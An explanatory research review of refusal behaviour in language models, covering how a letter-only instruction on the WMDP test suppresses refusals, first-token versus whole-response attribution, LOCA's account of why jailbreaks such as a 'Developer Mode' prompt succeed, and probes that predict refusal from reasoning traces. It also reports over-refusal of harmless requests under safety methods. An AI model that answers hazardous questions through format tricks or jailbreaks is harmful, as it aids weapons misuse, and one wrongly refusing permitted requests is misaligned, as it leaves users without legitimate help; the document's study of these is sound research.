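The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a test of hazardous knowledge with 3,668 four-option questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, used it to find out whether the multiple-choice format affects refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They put each question to the models in two forms:

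- In the multiple-choice form, they told the model to output only a letter and read its most probable first token. Anything other than A, B, C or D counted as a refusal.
- In the open form, they removed the options and reworded the question where necessary. They sampled ten responses from Llama and eight from Qwen, up to 256 tokens each, and searched them for refusal phrases.

Llama refused in 3,713 of its 36,680 open responses (about 10%), and Qwen in 375 of 29,344 (about 1.3%). The refusals clustered on certain questions, and Llama refused some of these in most of its ten runs. The models almost never refused in the multiple-choice form, even on questions they usually refused in the open form.

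The models also chose the correct letter about as often on questions they tended to refuse as on those they never refused, and correctness had no statistically significant correlation with the number of refusals. In several subject areas, the models were at least as accurate on the mostly refused questions as on the others, so not knowing the answer doesn't explain the refusals.

The open responses also show how well the first token signals refusal. "I" opened 99.5% of Llama's refusals and only 1.7% of its other responses. But refusals were much less common than other responses, so about 13% of all responses that began with "I" were not refusals. For Qwen, "I" and "As" together opened 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other responses, but refusals were so rare that about 40% of the responses with these openings were not refusals. The search that identified refusals looked for phrases such as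 "I cannot", which may make the first token look more reliable than it is.

### The instruction to give only a letter

The two forms differed in both their options and their instructions. To separate these effects, Epifantsev and colleagues kept the options and varied the instructions on 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in the open form but answered correctly in the multiple-choice form.

The probability of the refusal token "I" was about 0.5 when the prompt listed the options but didn't tell the model to reply with only a letter. Telling the model that exactly one option was correct left this probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding the instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three different wordings of the instruction had the same effect, whether in the user's message or the developer's.

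The instruction that makes the answer easy to score, rather than the options alone, therefore prevents most of these refusals. Guo and colleagues' forecasting test fits this result. When they deleted the quoted instruction to answer with a letter, the Qwen3 models no longer began their responses with one.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Choices Become Risks* that, across 14 models, forcing a model to choose between harmful options also weakens refusals, and that offering an option to refuse often restores them.

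### What happens inside the model

Epifantsev and colleagues looked for the cause with a tuned lens, a tool that converts the hidden state at each layer into an estimate of the next token's probabilities. In the multiple-choice form, the correct letter's probability rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The rise was the same whether or not the model tended to refuse the question in the open form. In the open form, the refusal token's probability rose gradually, starting around layer 11 in Llama and layer 16 in Qwen.

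They also measured how closely the hidden states pointed along the refusal direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. They took these measurements in Llama at layer 11, a few tokens before the end of the prompt:

| Prompt | Similarity to the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless comparison prompts | about 0.03 |
| Mostly refused questions, multiple-choice form | 0.035 to 0.038 |
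| Same questions, open form | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Harmful comparison prompts | about 0.34 |

The open form was about three times as close to the refusal direction as the multiple-choice form, which was barely distinguishable from harmless prompts. But even the questions that Llama usually refused were much nearer to harmless prompts than to harmful ones. The researchers found the direction using a different set of prompts, so it may fit WMDP questions poorly. Changing the prompt format could also change the hidden state for reasons unrelated to refusal.

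The researchers got more direct evidence by disabling attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They identified the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letters, then tested the effect of disabling them on questions they hadn't used to select the heads. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of the refusal token rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling ten randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect.

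The refusal token's probability had to rise somewhat because probabilities add up to 1. But if the lost probability had gone to all the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities, the refusal token would have risen only to about 0.011. The much larger rise suggests that these heads compete with refusal. Still, the correct letter remained about 13 times as probable as the refusal token, so Llama would nearly always have answered anyway, and these heads explain only a small part of why the refusals disappeared.

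The results for Qwen were weaker. Its similarities to the refusal direction were all close to zero, and the comparison used only 67 refused questions. Disabling the heads had much less effect on the correct letter, and the refusal token stayed near zero. The letter-only instruction had an effect in both models, but almost all the evidence for what causes it inside the network comes from Llama.

### Knowledge, but not refusal

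A high first-token score on WMDP is good evidence that a model can recognize correct answers to hazardous questions when it has to choose a letter. It doesn't show that the model could produce those answers without the options, which is harder.

A low score is weaker evidence of ignorance. In Cappelletti and colleagues' tests, Gemma-2-9B scored 33.9% on MMLU without a stem and 72.1% with one. A similar error on WMDP would make a model look less knowledgeable about weapons than it is. Before relying on a low score, a tester should check how much probability the model gave the answer letters, and either try a stem or read the model's written answers.

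A high or low score doesn't show whether the model would refuse. A model arguably has less reason to refuse a multiple-choice question, because a letter only selects from information the user already has, while an open answer may provide something new. If so, choosing a letter isn't necessarily a failure of safety training, but we also can't infer from the letter how the model would respond to a user who asks for the information directly.

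Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-ended results alongside multiple-choice safety scores. In their data, Llama refused about eight times as often as Qwen in the open-ended form, but this difference was not visible in the multiple-choice form, where both models had refusal rates near zero.

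## Explaining a refusal from the first token alone

Refusal rates and test scores measure what a model does. To find out why, researchers use attribution, which estimates how much each part of the prompt or the model's internals contributed to an output. If a model refuses the request "Can you make poison?", attribution should show how much each word mattered. But researchers must first choose which output to explain, and in many studies they choose the first token.

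### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a particular part of a model's hidden states causes an output. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that lead to different outputs, copies that part from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses this method to find out what makes a model cite a source. It compares the scores of two possible next tokens: the bracket that opens a citation and the full stop that ends the sentence without one. The "clean" run contains a relevant document, the "corrupted" run contains an irrelevant one, and the effect of a patch is

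$$\text{effect}=\frac{\text{patched difference}-\text{corrupted difference}}{\text{clean difference}-\text{corrupted difference}}$$

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the preference for citing.

Patching gives better evidence of a cause than watching a word become more probable. Howard and colleagues traced 17 refusals through the layers of a model and found that "sorry" had become the top-ranked word by block 23 in all of them. They point out that this doesn't show where in the model the refusals originated.

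Every citation in that study starts with the same bracket, so one token is a natural target. A refusal takes several words, and researchers use its first token mainly to save computation. In one check, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) made 20 patches to each of 200 prompts at seven layers, or 28,000 patches. Reading the first token takes one pass through the model per patch. Generating 512-token responses instead would take up to 14 million passes, and a judge would then have to label all 28,000 responses.

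Looking at the response is more practical in smaller studies. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) used 160 pairs of prompts and measured how often a patch triggered a refusal response.

### LOCA: why one wording works and another doesn't

Kumar and Ahuja's check was part of their work on LOCA, which they introduced in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. A jailbreak is a rewording that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. LOCA takes a refused request and a successful jailbreak of it, and searches for the smallest set of internal changes that makes the model refuse the jailbreak too.

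The changes should also be interpretable, so LOCA changes the strength of one "concept" at one prompt token at a time instead of copying whole hidden states. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state down into many directions, each of which tends to be active on a recognizable kind of text.

The objective is the KL divergence between two first-token distributions:

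$$\mathcal{L}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_o\,\|\,\tilde p_j\big)$$

Here $p_o$ is the distribution after the original request and $\tilde p_j$ is the distribution after the patched jailbreak. Arditi and colleagues' refusal score adds up the probabilities of a few chosen tokens, whereas this measure covers the whole vocabulary. LOCA then works as follows:

1. It pairs each token of the jailbreak with a token of the original request, repeating or skipping tokens where the lengths differ.
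2. It estimates, for every token and every concept, how much the divergence would change if the concept had the same strength as in the original request.
3. It makes the change with the largest estimated reduction.
4. It runs the model again, recomputes the divergence and the estimates, and returns to step 3.

The estimate in step 2 saves most of the computation, because one layer of a long jailbreak can offer tens of millions of combinations of token and concept. For token $i$ and concept direction $\mathbf{v}$, it is

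$$d(i,\mathbf{v})=\big[\nabla_{\mathbf{h}_{j,i}}\mathcal{L}\cdot\mathbf{v}\big]\,\big[(\mathbf{h}_{o,i}-\mathbf{h}_{j,i})\cdot\mathbf{v}\big]$$

where $\mathbf{h}_{j,i}$ is the jailbreak's hidden state and $\mathbf{h}_{o,i}$ is the matching one from the original request. The first bracket is the slope of the divergence along the concept, and the second is the distance that the patch would move. With a slope of −0.5 and a distance of 1.5, the estimated change is −0.75. In the check with 28,000 patches, the estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual changes.

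In Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA needed about six changes on average to induce refusal. Two earlier methods, which average their estimates over all tokens and rank the concepts only once, usually failed even after 20. LOCA needed about nine changes in the middle layers of Gemma 3, ten in Qwen3 and twelve in Gemma 2.

In one example, a jailbreak told Llama to act as if it were in a privileged "Developer Mode". Two patches at layer 11 were enough to bring the divergence down to 0.04. The first strengthened a concept associated with harmful requests at the template's "assistant" token, after which the divergence was 0.77. The second weakened a concept associated with requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak had hidden the harmful intent and made the request resemble a harmless programming task.

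The explanation at layer 3 was less clear. It needed five patches, and the last one strengthened a concept associated with harmless questions, which should have made a refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja suspect they misread this concept.

### How well the first token stands for refusal in LOCA

In these results, a refusal counts as induced when the model's most probable first token matches the first token of the original refusal. Kumar and Ahuja tested this shortcut in two ways.

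They first counted how often the responses to the original request and its successful jailbreak already began with the same word. This happened in 102 of 1,018 Llama cases (10.0%) and 82 of 1,504 Gemma 2 cases (5.5%). Most kinds of jailbreak rarely produced a match, but a few produced one very often, so a researcher can largely predict where the shortcut will fail.

The low counts show that LOCA usually has a difference to remove, but not that removing it produces a refusal. Checking that requires the full response, which Kumar and Ahuja examined for 50 randomly chosen Llama cases. At every layer, an automatic grader judged fewer responses to be successful jailbreaks after LOCA's patches than after those of either earlier method.

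This supports the ranking of the three methods. But the researchers made all 20 patches before generating these responses, so the check doesn't show whether the model would have kept refusing after only six patches. The grader also looked for harmful answers rather than refusals, and Kumar and Ahuja noticed that it sometimes labeled a successful jailbreak as harmless.

They describe two failures in detail. In one, the original refusal began "I understand you're asking about", while the jailbroken response began "I cannot fulfill your request". The model refused for two sentences and then complied, so this response was a reversal. In the other, the original refusal began "I cannot", and the jailbroken response was a numbered list that began with the Roman numeral I.

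LOCA can't explain such cases because its objective is already close to zero. Suppose the original request gives "I" a probability of 0.95 and "Sure" 0.05. If the jailbreak reverses these probabilities, the divergence is 2.65, and LOCA can search for changes that reduce it. If the jailbreak gives "I" 0.93 and "Sure" 0.07, the divergence is only 0.003. The slope is also close to zero, since the divergence is lowest when the two distributions are equal. LOCA then has almost no basis for ranking the changes, and the first token already counts as a refusal before LOCA patches anything.

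Kumar and Ahuja suggest extending the objective to the first few output positions. This should help with the Roman numeral, because the next token would differ. It would help less with the reversal, where the second words are "understand" and "cannot". The objective would no longer be zero, but it would measure the difference between two ways of starting a refusal rather than the difference that matters, which comes two sentences later.

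### Scoring the whole response

The case for using only the first token to save computation is strongest when the researcher needs a new response after every change. If the response already exists, the model can compute the probabilities of all its tokens in one pass. A researcher can then alter the prompt and measure how probable the original response still is.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to compare the prompt words behind a model's answers with those behind its explanations of them. The target is the sequence log-probability, the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the response.

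The cost is still considerable, because attribution needs many altered prompts. One of the methods they used tests 500 versions of each input.

ContextCite, a method from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), needs far fewer. It traces a response back to the documents or other background text that the model received with the question:

1. It divides the text into parts, usually sentences.
2. It removes random sets of sentences and computes the probability of the original response each time.
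3. It fits a linear model that predicts this probability (on a log-odds scale) from which sentences are present. The weight of each sentence is its attribution score.

ContextCite fits the linear model so that most weights are zero, because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite can also explain a single statement within the response.

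Removing one word at a time can miss important words that overlap in meaning. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024) give the example of the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". If either "doctor" or "patient" is missing, the model can infer it from the other, so each appears unimportant, and "his" may get the highest score. Their method, XPrompt, searches for the group of $k$ words whose joint removal most reduces the probability of the complete response. It starts with the words that have the largest gradients, then tries random swaps and keeps those that lower the probability further.

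In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) compare the response's probability under the actual prompt with its average probability over all the tokens that could have stood in the word's position, weighted by how likely each token is. This method doesn't require deleting the word.

Researchers studying models' internals have also begun to use targets longer than the first token. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, choose which attention heads to modify by comparing contrasting long responses, and refusal is one of their three test cases. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, extend activation patching to several tokens to study refusal.

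### When the two targets name different words

A two-token response is enough to show how the choice of target can change the explanation. Suppose a model answers "Can you make poison?" with "I can't", and a researcher removes one word of the prompt at a time. These probabilities are invented:

| Prompt | "I" | "can't" after "I" | "I can't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Without "you" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
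| Without "poison" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Removing "you" cuts the probability that the first token is "I" from 0.90 to 0.30, while removing "poison" cuts it only to 0.80, so "you" seems more important if we look only at the first token. But "poison" matters most to the whole response, because removing it cuts the probability of "I can't" from 0.81 to 0.08. The first token only helps explain why the model spoke about itself, which it would also do in the answer "I can", so we need the second token to explain why it refused.

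The two targets would agree if the model nearly always continued the same way after its first token, whatever the prompt. Removing a word from the prompt would then hardly change the probabilities of the later tokens, and the first token would account for almost the whole difference. First-token attribution is therefore most reliable for responses whose openings determine the outcome.

Whole-response scores have a different weakness because they explain the exact wording. If the refusal were "I can't help you make poison", removing "poison" from the prompt would lower the probability of the last word even if the model still refused. A long refusal that discusses the topic could contain dozens of such words. ContextCite can also explain a single statement, which would help here because a researcher could target the words "can't help". But ContextCite and XPrompt were tested on tasks such as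 summarization and question answering, so how well they explain refusals is still an open question.

### The self-attribution fallacy

After the first token, the model's own output becomes part of its input, so attribution methods can assign credit to those tokens too. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that an attribution score has no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies the quantity being explained, what is held fixed, the target output, how the model generates text, and which tokens can receive credit.

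Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all the earlier tokens can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Both results are correct answers to different questions. The self-attribution fallacy is concluding that the prompt didn't matter because the model's own words received most of the credit.

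The mistake can lead a developer to fix the wrong thing. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and attribution points to the words just before it. The developer might rule out the source document and change how the model generates text, when a misleading passage in the document caused the error.

Nguyen measured how attribution was divided between the prompt and the model's own words, using a small open model and 120 factual questions with answers of up to 16 tokens. On average, 29% went to the model's own words, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt and 36% to the chat template. When Nguyen held the model's words fixed and gave credit only to the prompt, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens stayed the same.

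Explaining only the first token avoids this fallacy, since the model hasn't written anything yet. But it can't show how the prompt affects later tokens through the words the model has already written. A harmful request may lead the model to write "I'm sorry, but I", after which "can't" is likely under almost any prompt. An explanation of "can't" that holds the earlier words fixed would attribute little of it to the request, even though the request caused those words.

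Newer methods try to include this indirect route. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each new token as a separate prediction from a growing input. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes FlashTrace, which explains a span of output and traces influence back through the model's own words for a limited number of steps.

### One intervention or one at every step

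In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied a refusal that doesn't seem to arise in a single pass. They examined Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and major Indian languages. Such models often refuse a harmful request in English but comply with the same request in another language. Sarvam-30B distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in all six languages tested, and the direction that separated them was nearly the same in each.

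Kompella and Mahajan added this harm direction to the hidden state at layer 10 of the model's 19 layers, numbered from 0, during one forward pass. They then estimated the log-probability of a refusal token at later layers:

| Layer | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | +1.70 |
| 12 | +1.62 |
| 14 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −1.31 |

The intervention made the refusal token about five times as probable at layer 10 but less probable at the output.

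The researchers then added the same direction at layer 10 each time the model generated a token. This turned 65% of the harmful responses into refusals, while the model refused only 4% of harmless prompts. A random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases. (In a separate comparison of layers, the same intervention at layer 10 had a success rate of 80%, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

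The harm direction can produce a refusal over the course of a response, but a test based on one forward pass would have suggested that it has no influence on refusal. An internal signal with no measured effect on the first token may still matter later in the response.

The two results can't be compared directly because Kompella and Mahajan judged the single intervention by a token's probability and the repeated one by the finished response. Even without the intervention, the refusal token had a log-probability of about −38 at the output, or a probability of about $2\times10^{-17}$. The model was clearly about to write something else, much as in Guo and colleagues' forecasting test. We therefore don't know how many responses would have ended in refusal if the researchers had intervened once and let the model continue normally.

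They tested repeated intervention only in this model, which writes a thinking trace before its answer. An intervention has less time to fade in a model that refuses in its first few words. LOCA's patches may also last longer, because they change the prompt's hidden states, which the model can use at every later step.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) gives separate evidence that the effect of one intervention can fade. It found that changing the hidden state at one token had little effect on the hidden state at the next token, and it recommends repeating the change throughout the response.

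But a single intervention is sometimes enough to change the whole response. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) strengthened an internal feature linked to reasoning, only at the first generated token. When the prompt asked for a direct answer to a school maths problem, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 24.5% to 73.3% and its average response length from 17 tokens to 83. Accuracy hardly changed on difficult science questions, where step-by-step reasoning didn't help either.

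A likely reason for the difference is that the intervention changed what the model wrote first. Once the response had begun as a worked solution, the model could continue it without further intervention, as it does after a forced opening. In the next-token experiment that found little carry-over, the researchers supplied the next token themselves, so the intervention couldn't change the text. The effect of a brief intervention may therefore last if it changes the words the model writes, and fade if it changes only the hidden state.

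## Reading the outcome from the first thinking token

In June 2026, Ri and colleagues tested whether the first token of a reasoning model's thinking trace predicts if the model will refuse a request. They used four open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The hidden state at the first thinking token predicted refusal quite well, while the token itself predicted almost nothing. The hidden state was predictive even though a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and could identify a request as harmful partway through and switch to refusing.

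### The prompts and the position of the probe

The researchers used 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 harmless ones. Most of the harmful prompts were disguised requests from the WildJailbreak collection, and the rest concerned threats to national security and public safety. The harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous, came from five collections that test for wrongful refusals.

Prediction would have been trivial on easier prompts such as those in AdvBench, where three of the four models complied with only about 4% of the requests. On the harder prompts, compliance with harmful requests ranged from 26.5% for GPT-OSS to 86.9% for Qwen.

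Each model answered every prompt once, and four safety classifiers labeled the final answer without seeing the trace.

The probe's input is the final-layer hidden state of the first token inside the thinking block, after all the template's markers. As the paper defines it, the model computes this state after the first token and uses it to predict the second, so the claim that the outcome is readable "before any visible thinking" is off by one token. This matters little, because the first token contains almost no information about the outcome and the researchers also found the signal at the end of the prompt.

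The probe is a logistic regression on the 100 directions along which the hidden states vary most. The researchers split the prompts into five parts and predicted the outcomes for each part with a probe trained on the other four.

### A predictive hidden state and an uninformative word

On harmful and harmless prompts combined, the AUROC for predicting refusal was:

| Model | Hidden state at the first thinking token | First thinking token as text |
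|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.499 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.949 | 0.500 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.939 | 0.601 |

The paper's summary gives a lower range for the hidden state, 0.84 to 0.95, with a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.88. The lower range may come from scoring the harmful and harmless prompts separately. This is a stricter test because the probe can't raise its score by telling the two groups apart.

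The first word doesn't help predict the outcome because it hardly varies. *First Token Matters* examined models trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1, and nearly all their responses to harmful requests began with "Okay" or "Alright", including those that ended in refusal.

That word can't predict which responses will be refusals, because it is the same in every response, but changing it had a large effect. Forcing the trace to begin with "Safety" cut the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests from 37.4% to 4.5% in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in a 7-billion-parameter one. The full phrase "Let's think about safety first." lowered the rates slightly less, to 10.5% and 24.6%.

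### Where the signal appears and fades

To find out where the signal arises, Ri and colleagues trained separate probes at 20 evenly spaced positions in the prompt. In all four models, prediction was weak through most of the prompt and improved sharply near the end. One would expect this if the model combines information from the whole request at the point where it has to start responding.

The researchers also measured how far apart the refusals and compliances lay at each point in the trace, using a Fisher discriminant ratio:

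$$J(t)=\frac{\lVert\mu_R(t)-\mu_C(t)\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W(t)}$$

Here $\mu_R(t)$ and $\mu_C(t)$ are the average hidden states of the two groups at position $t$, and the denominator is the total variance within the groups. If the squared distance between the averages is 4 and the variance is 20, the ratio is 0.2. If the variance doubles and the distance stays the same, the ratio falls to 0.1.

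The ratio was high at the first token, dropped through the middle of the trace and rose again at the end. It followed the same pattern in five other models, including the larger Qwen3-32B.

The valley may appear because the traces vary more in content midway through, which is a simpler explanation than the models becoming less committed while they think. Nearly every trace starts with the same word, so the hidden states there differ mainly because the prompts differ. Halfway through, one trace may be restating the request while another is planning an answer. These differences add variance within each group, which lowers the ratio whether or not the likely outcome has changed.

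### How settled the answer is after a fifth of the trace

To measure how settled the outcome was during the trace, the researchers used resampling. They generated eight traces for each prompt and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each cut, they had the model write eight final answers. If $q$ is the share of those answers that refuse, the continuation variance is the average over the traces of

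$$4q(1-q)$$

If all eight answers refuse or all eight comply, the value is 0. If seven refuse and one complies, $q$ is 0.875 and the value is $4\times0.875\times0.125$, or about 0.44. An even split gives 1. If each answer were decided by a fair coin toss, the value would average 0.875 rather than 1, because some sets of eight would split unevenly by chance.

The measured value was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the trace in every model, and it fell further when the trace was cut later. Ri and colleagues conclude that the models mostly follow the course set at the start of the trace instead of revising it.

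Some cases could still be undecided with an average this low. If one trace in five were a coin toss at the 20% mark and the other four were certain, the average would be 0.175. A low average could also come largely from prompts whose outcome was never in doubt. The researchers didn't report the variance with none of the trace fixed, so the result doesn't show how much of the agreement existed before the model started thinking.

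A fifth of a trace is also much more than its first token. In a 1,000-token trace, it is 200 tokens, enough for several sentences, any of which could decide the outcome. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi found in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) that in models trained on another model's traces, small differences in the opening sentence can fully determine whether the model refuses.

Continuation variance also misses changes between cuts, because it only compares answers written from the same cut. A model might comply in all eight answers when its thinking is cut off at 20% and refuse in all eight when it finishes thinking. The variance would be zero at both points even though the additional thinking reversed the outcome.

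The overall rates partly fill this gap. When given more of the trace, most of the models complied somewhat more often with both harmful and harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS refused more often. Making the models think past their natural stopping point changed the rates little. But opposite changes on different prompts could cancel out in these rates.

### Does thinking change the answer?

The researchers also compared the models with thinking switched on and off. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt in each setting and took the majority outcome. This outcome was the same in both settings for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful.

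At the low end of this range, thinking changed the usual outcome for about three prompts in ten, but it didn't make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With thinking on, Qwen, Olmo and Phi wrongly refused fewer harmless requests but complied with more harmful ones, and GPT-OSS changed in the opposite direction. The results were largely the same under more lenient measures that also counted smaller changes, though Phi differed slightly.

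Traces sometimes appear to switch between refusing and complying. To test whether these switches affect the final answer, Ri and colleagues drew four traces for each of 500 prompts and had three frontier models label every sentence as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, contained at least one switch. The researchers then drew 100 final answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it.

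About 74% of the swings happened when the outcome was already "locked", meaning at least 95 of the 100 answers from before the swing ended the same way. Overall, 71% to 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect on the final answer. The others nearly always moved it in the direction the text suggested.

Some of the swings without a statistically significant effect may still have had a small one. With 100 answers on each side, an increase in refusals from 50% to 60% would usually not be significant. About a quarter of the swings came before the outcome was settled, so the traces don't just follow a decision that has already been made.

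*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports a similar lack of recovery. In the four models tested, reasoning on safety-related prompts rarely became harmful, but when it did, the final answer tended to become more harmful too.

### What safety interventions changed

If a model mostly continues the way it starts, a safety reminder at the beginning of the trace should make it refuse more often, whether or not the request is harmful. Ri and colleagues tested this with SafePath, a method that begins the trace with "Let's think about safety first."

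| Model | Complied with harmful requests, before → after | Refused harmless requests, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 68.2% | 6.0% → 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 22.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% |

Every model refused more of both kinds of request. Two other methods, which insert reminders or checks later in the trace, mostly had the same effect or very little effect. All three made swings rarer in nearly every case, and one reduced Phi's average from 0.66 swings per trace to 0.03.

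Training methods produced larger changes but the same tradeoff. Training with a method called ThinkSafe cut Qwen's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusal of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%. Another method, STAR-1, had the reverse effect on GPT-OSS, which refused far fewer harmless requests but complied with 71.7% of harmful ones. None of the nine methods improved both rates for any of the four models.

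Training could also weaken the first-token signal. Methods that trained a model on its own traces left the probe about as accurate as before, while methods that used traces from elsewhere lowered its AUROC by 0.11 on average. So a probe's accuracy on one version of a model may not carry over to a version trained differently.

The SafePath results also show that the outcome wasn't fixed when the model finished reading the prompt. The hidden states at the end of the prompt stayed the same, as with Kwon's forced openings, yet Olmo's compliance with harmful requests fell by about 40 percentage points. Ghosal and colleagues likewise restored safe behavior with reminders in the first few reasoning steps.

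### What the probe may be detecting

A probe that predicts refusal may be detecting how harmful the request is instead of a decision to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found different directions in hidden-state space for harmfulness and refusal. According to the paper, a model may internally represent a request as harmless and still refuse it.

The refusal rates provide a test of the simplest version of this explanation, which is that the probes detected only whether a prompt came from a harmful collection. In the main test, GPT-OSS refused about 1,840 of the 2,500 harmful prompts and about 1,300 of the 2,885 harmless ones. Predicting refusal for every harmful prompt and compliance for every harmless one would correctly label 59% of the refusals and 71% of the compliances, for a balanced accuracy of about 65%. The same rule would have a balanced accuracy of 55%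 to 61% for the other three models. Ri and colleagues' probes had a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, so they must have detected something more.

They could still have detected how harmful the prompt looks to the model. Many of the harmless prompts sound dangerous and many of the harmful ones are disguised, so apparent harmfulness could predict refusal much better than the true label does.

The probes may also have relied on the style of each collection. GPT-OSS refused 58.1% of the harmless prompts from one collection and 3.0% of those from another, so recognizing the source of a prompt would help to predict the outcome. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) showed that such shortcuts can fail on new data. Its probes for harmful prompts were more than 98% accurate on familiar collections, but a probe on Llama-3.1-8B recognized only 29.0% of the harmful prompts in a new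 one. Simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

In another test, Wang and colleagues rewrote harmful prompts to make them harmless but kept their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labeled most of them harmful. These probes predicted the type of prompt, not the model's response, so the results don't apply directly to Ri and colleagues' probes. But Ri and colleagues tested their probes on prompts from the same collections they had trained on, and their text-only comparison used the first thinking token, which is less demanding than a comparison with a classifier given the prompt.

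A third possibility is that the probe picks up what the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) trained a probe to read a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's final answer to multiple-choice questions. Just before the model first mentioned an option it would not end up choosing, the probe pointed to that option 79.4% of the time and to the final answer 30.3% of the time. One of the study's control checks failed in this setting, so the paper presents the result only as a description of the data. Similarly, a first-token probe in a safety test could be detecting that the model is about to write an opening sentence such as "The user wants something dangerous", which may then lead to the refusal.

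In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a signal affects the outcome for a different choice, whether a reasoning model calls an external tool. A probe could predict the choice before the model started reasoning. When they pushed the model's hidden states along the direction they had found for this choice, between 7% and 79% of the choices flipped, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new choice instead of resisting it.

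Ri and colleagues didn't alter their models' hidden states. The closest evidence for refusals comes from *First Token Matters*, where adding the refusal direction only at the first generated token cut the attack success rate from 37.4% to 7.4% in one model and from 49.2% to 15.0% in the other. The state at the start of the trace can therefore affect the outcome, but it is unclear whether the information that Ri and colleagues' probes used has this effect.

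### Models that are harder to predict early

Other reasoning models give a weaker early signal. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) used a probe to predict whether models that had learned to reason from maths and science examples would answer harmful requests safely. They measured the probe's performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of its "safe" predictions that were correct with the share of safe answers it found. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the score rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning trace to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that a reliable prediction requires about half the trace.

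An F1 score can't be compared directly with an AUROC, and the models differ too. It probably also matters that Chan and colleagues used only harmful requests, so their probe couldn't benefit from differences between harmful and harmless prompts.

*Why2Speak* (2026) reports an even later signal in a model that reasons about whether to intervene or abstain. Through most of the reasoning, a probe on the hidden states did little better than a prediction from the text. Its AUROC then rose sharply to 0.976 at the end. Without reasoning, a probe on the prompt already reached 0.997. A model's choice can therefore form during its reasoning, so Ri and colleagues' finding doesn't hold for all reasoning models.

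### When compliance is rare

Even an accurate probe can be wrong most of the time when it predicts a rare outcome. Suppose a well-trained model complies with one harmful prompt in 20, and a probe correctly labels 88% of the compliances and 88% of the refusals, the top of the range that Ri and colleagues reported. Out of 1,000 harmful prompts, the model complies with 50 and refuses 950. The probe predicts compliance for 44 of the 50, but also for 114 of the 950. The share of its predicted compliances that are real is

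$$\frac{0.88\times0.05}{0.88\times0.05+0.12\times0.95}=\frac{44}{158}\approx0.28$$

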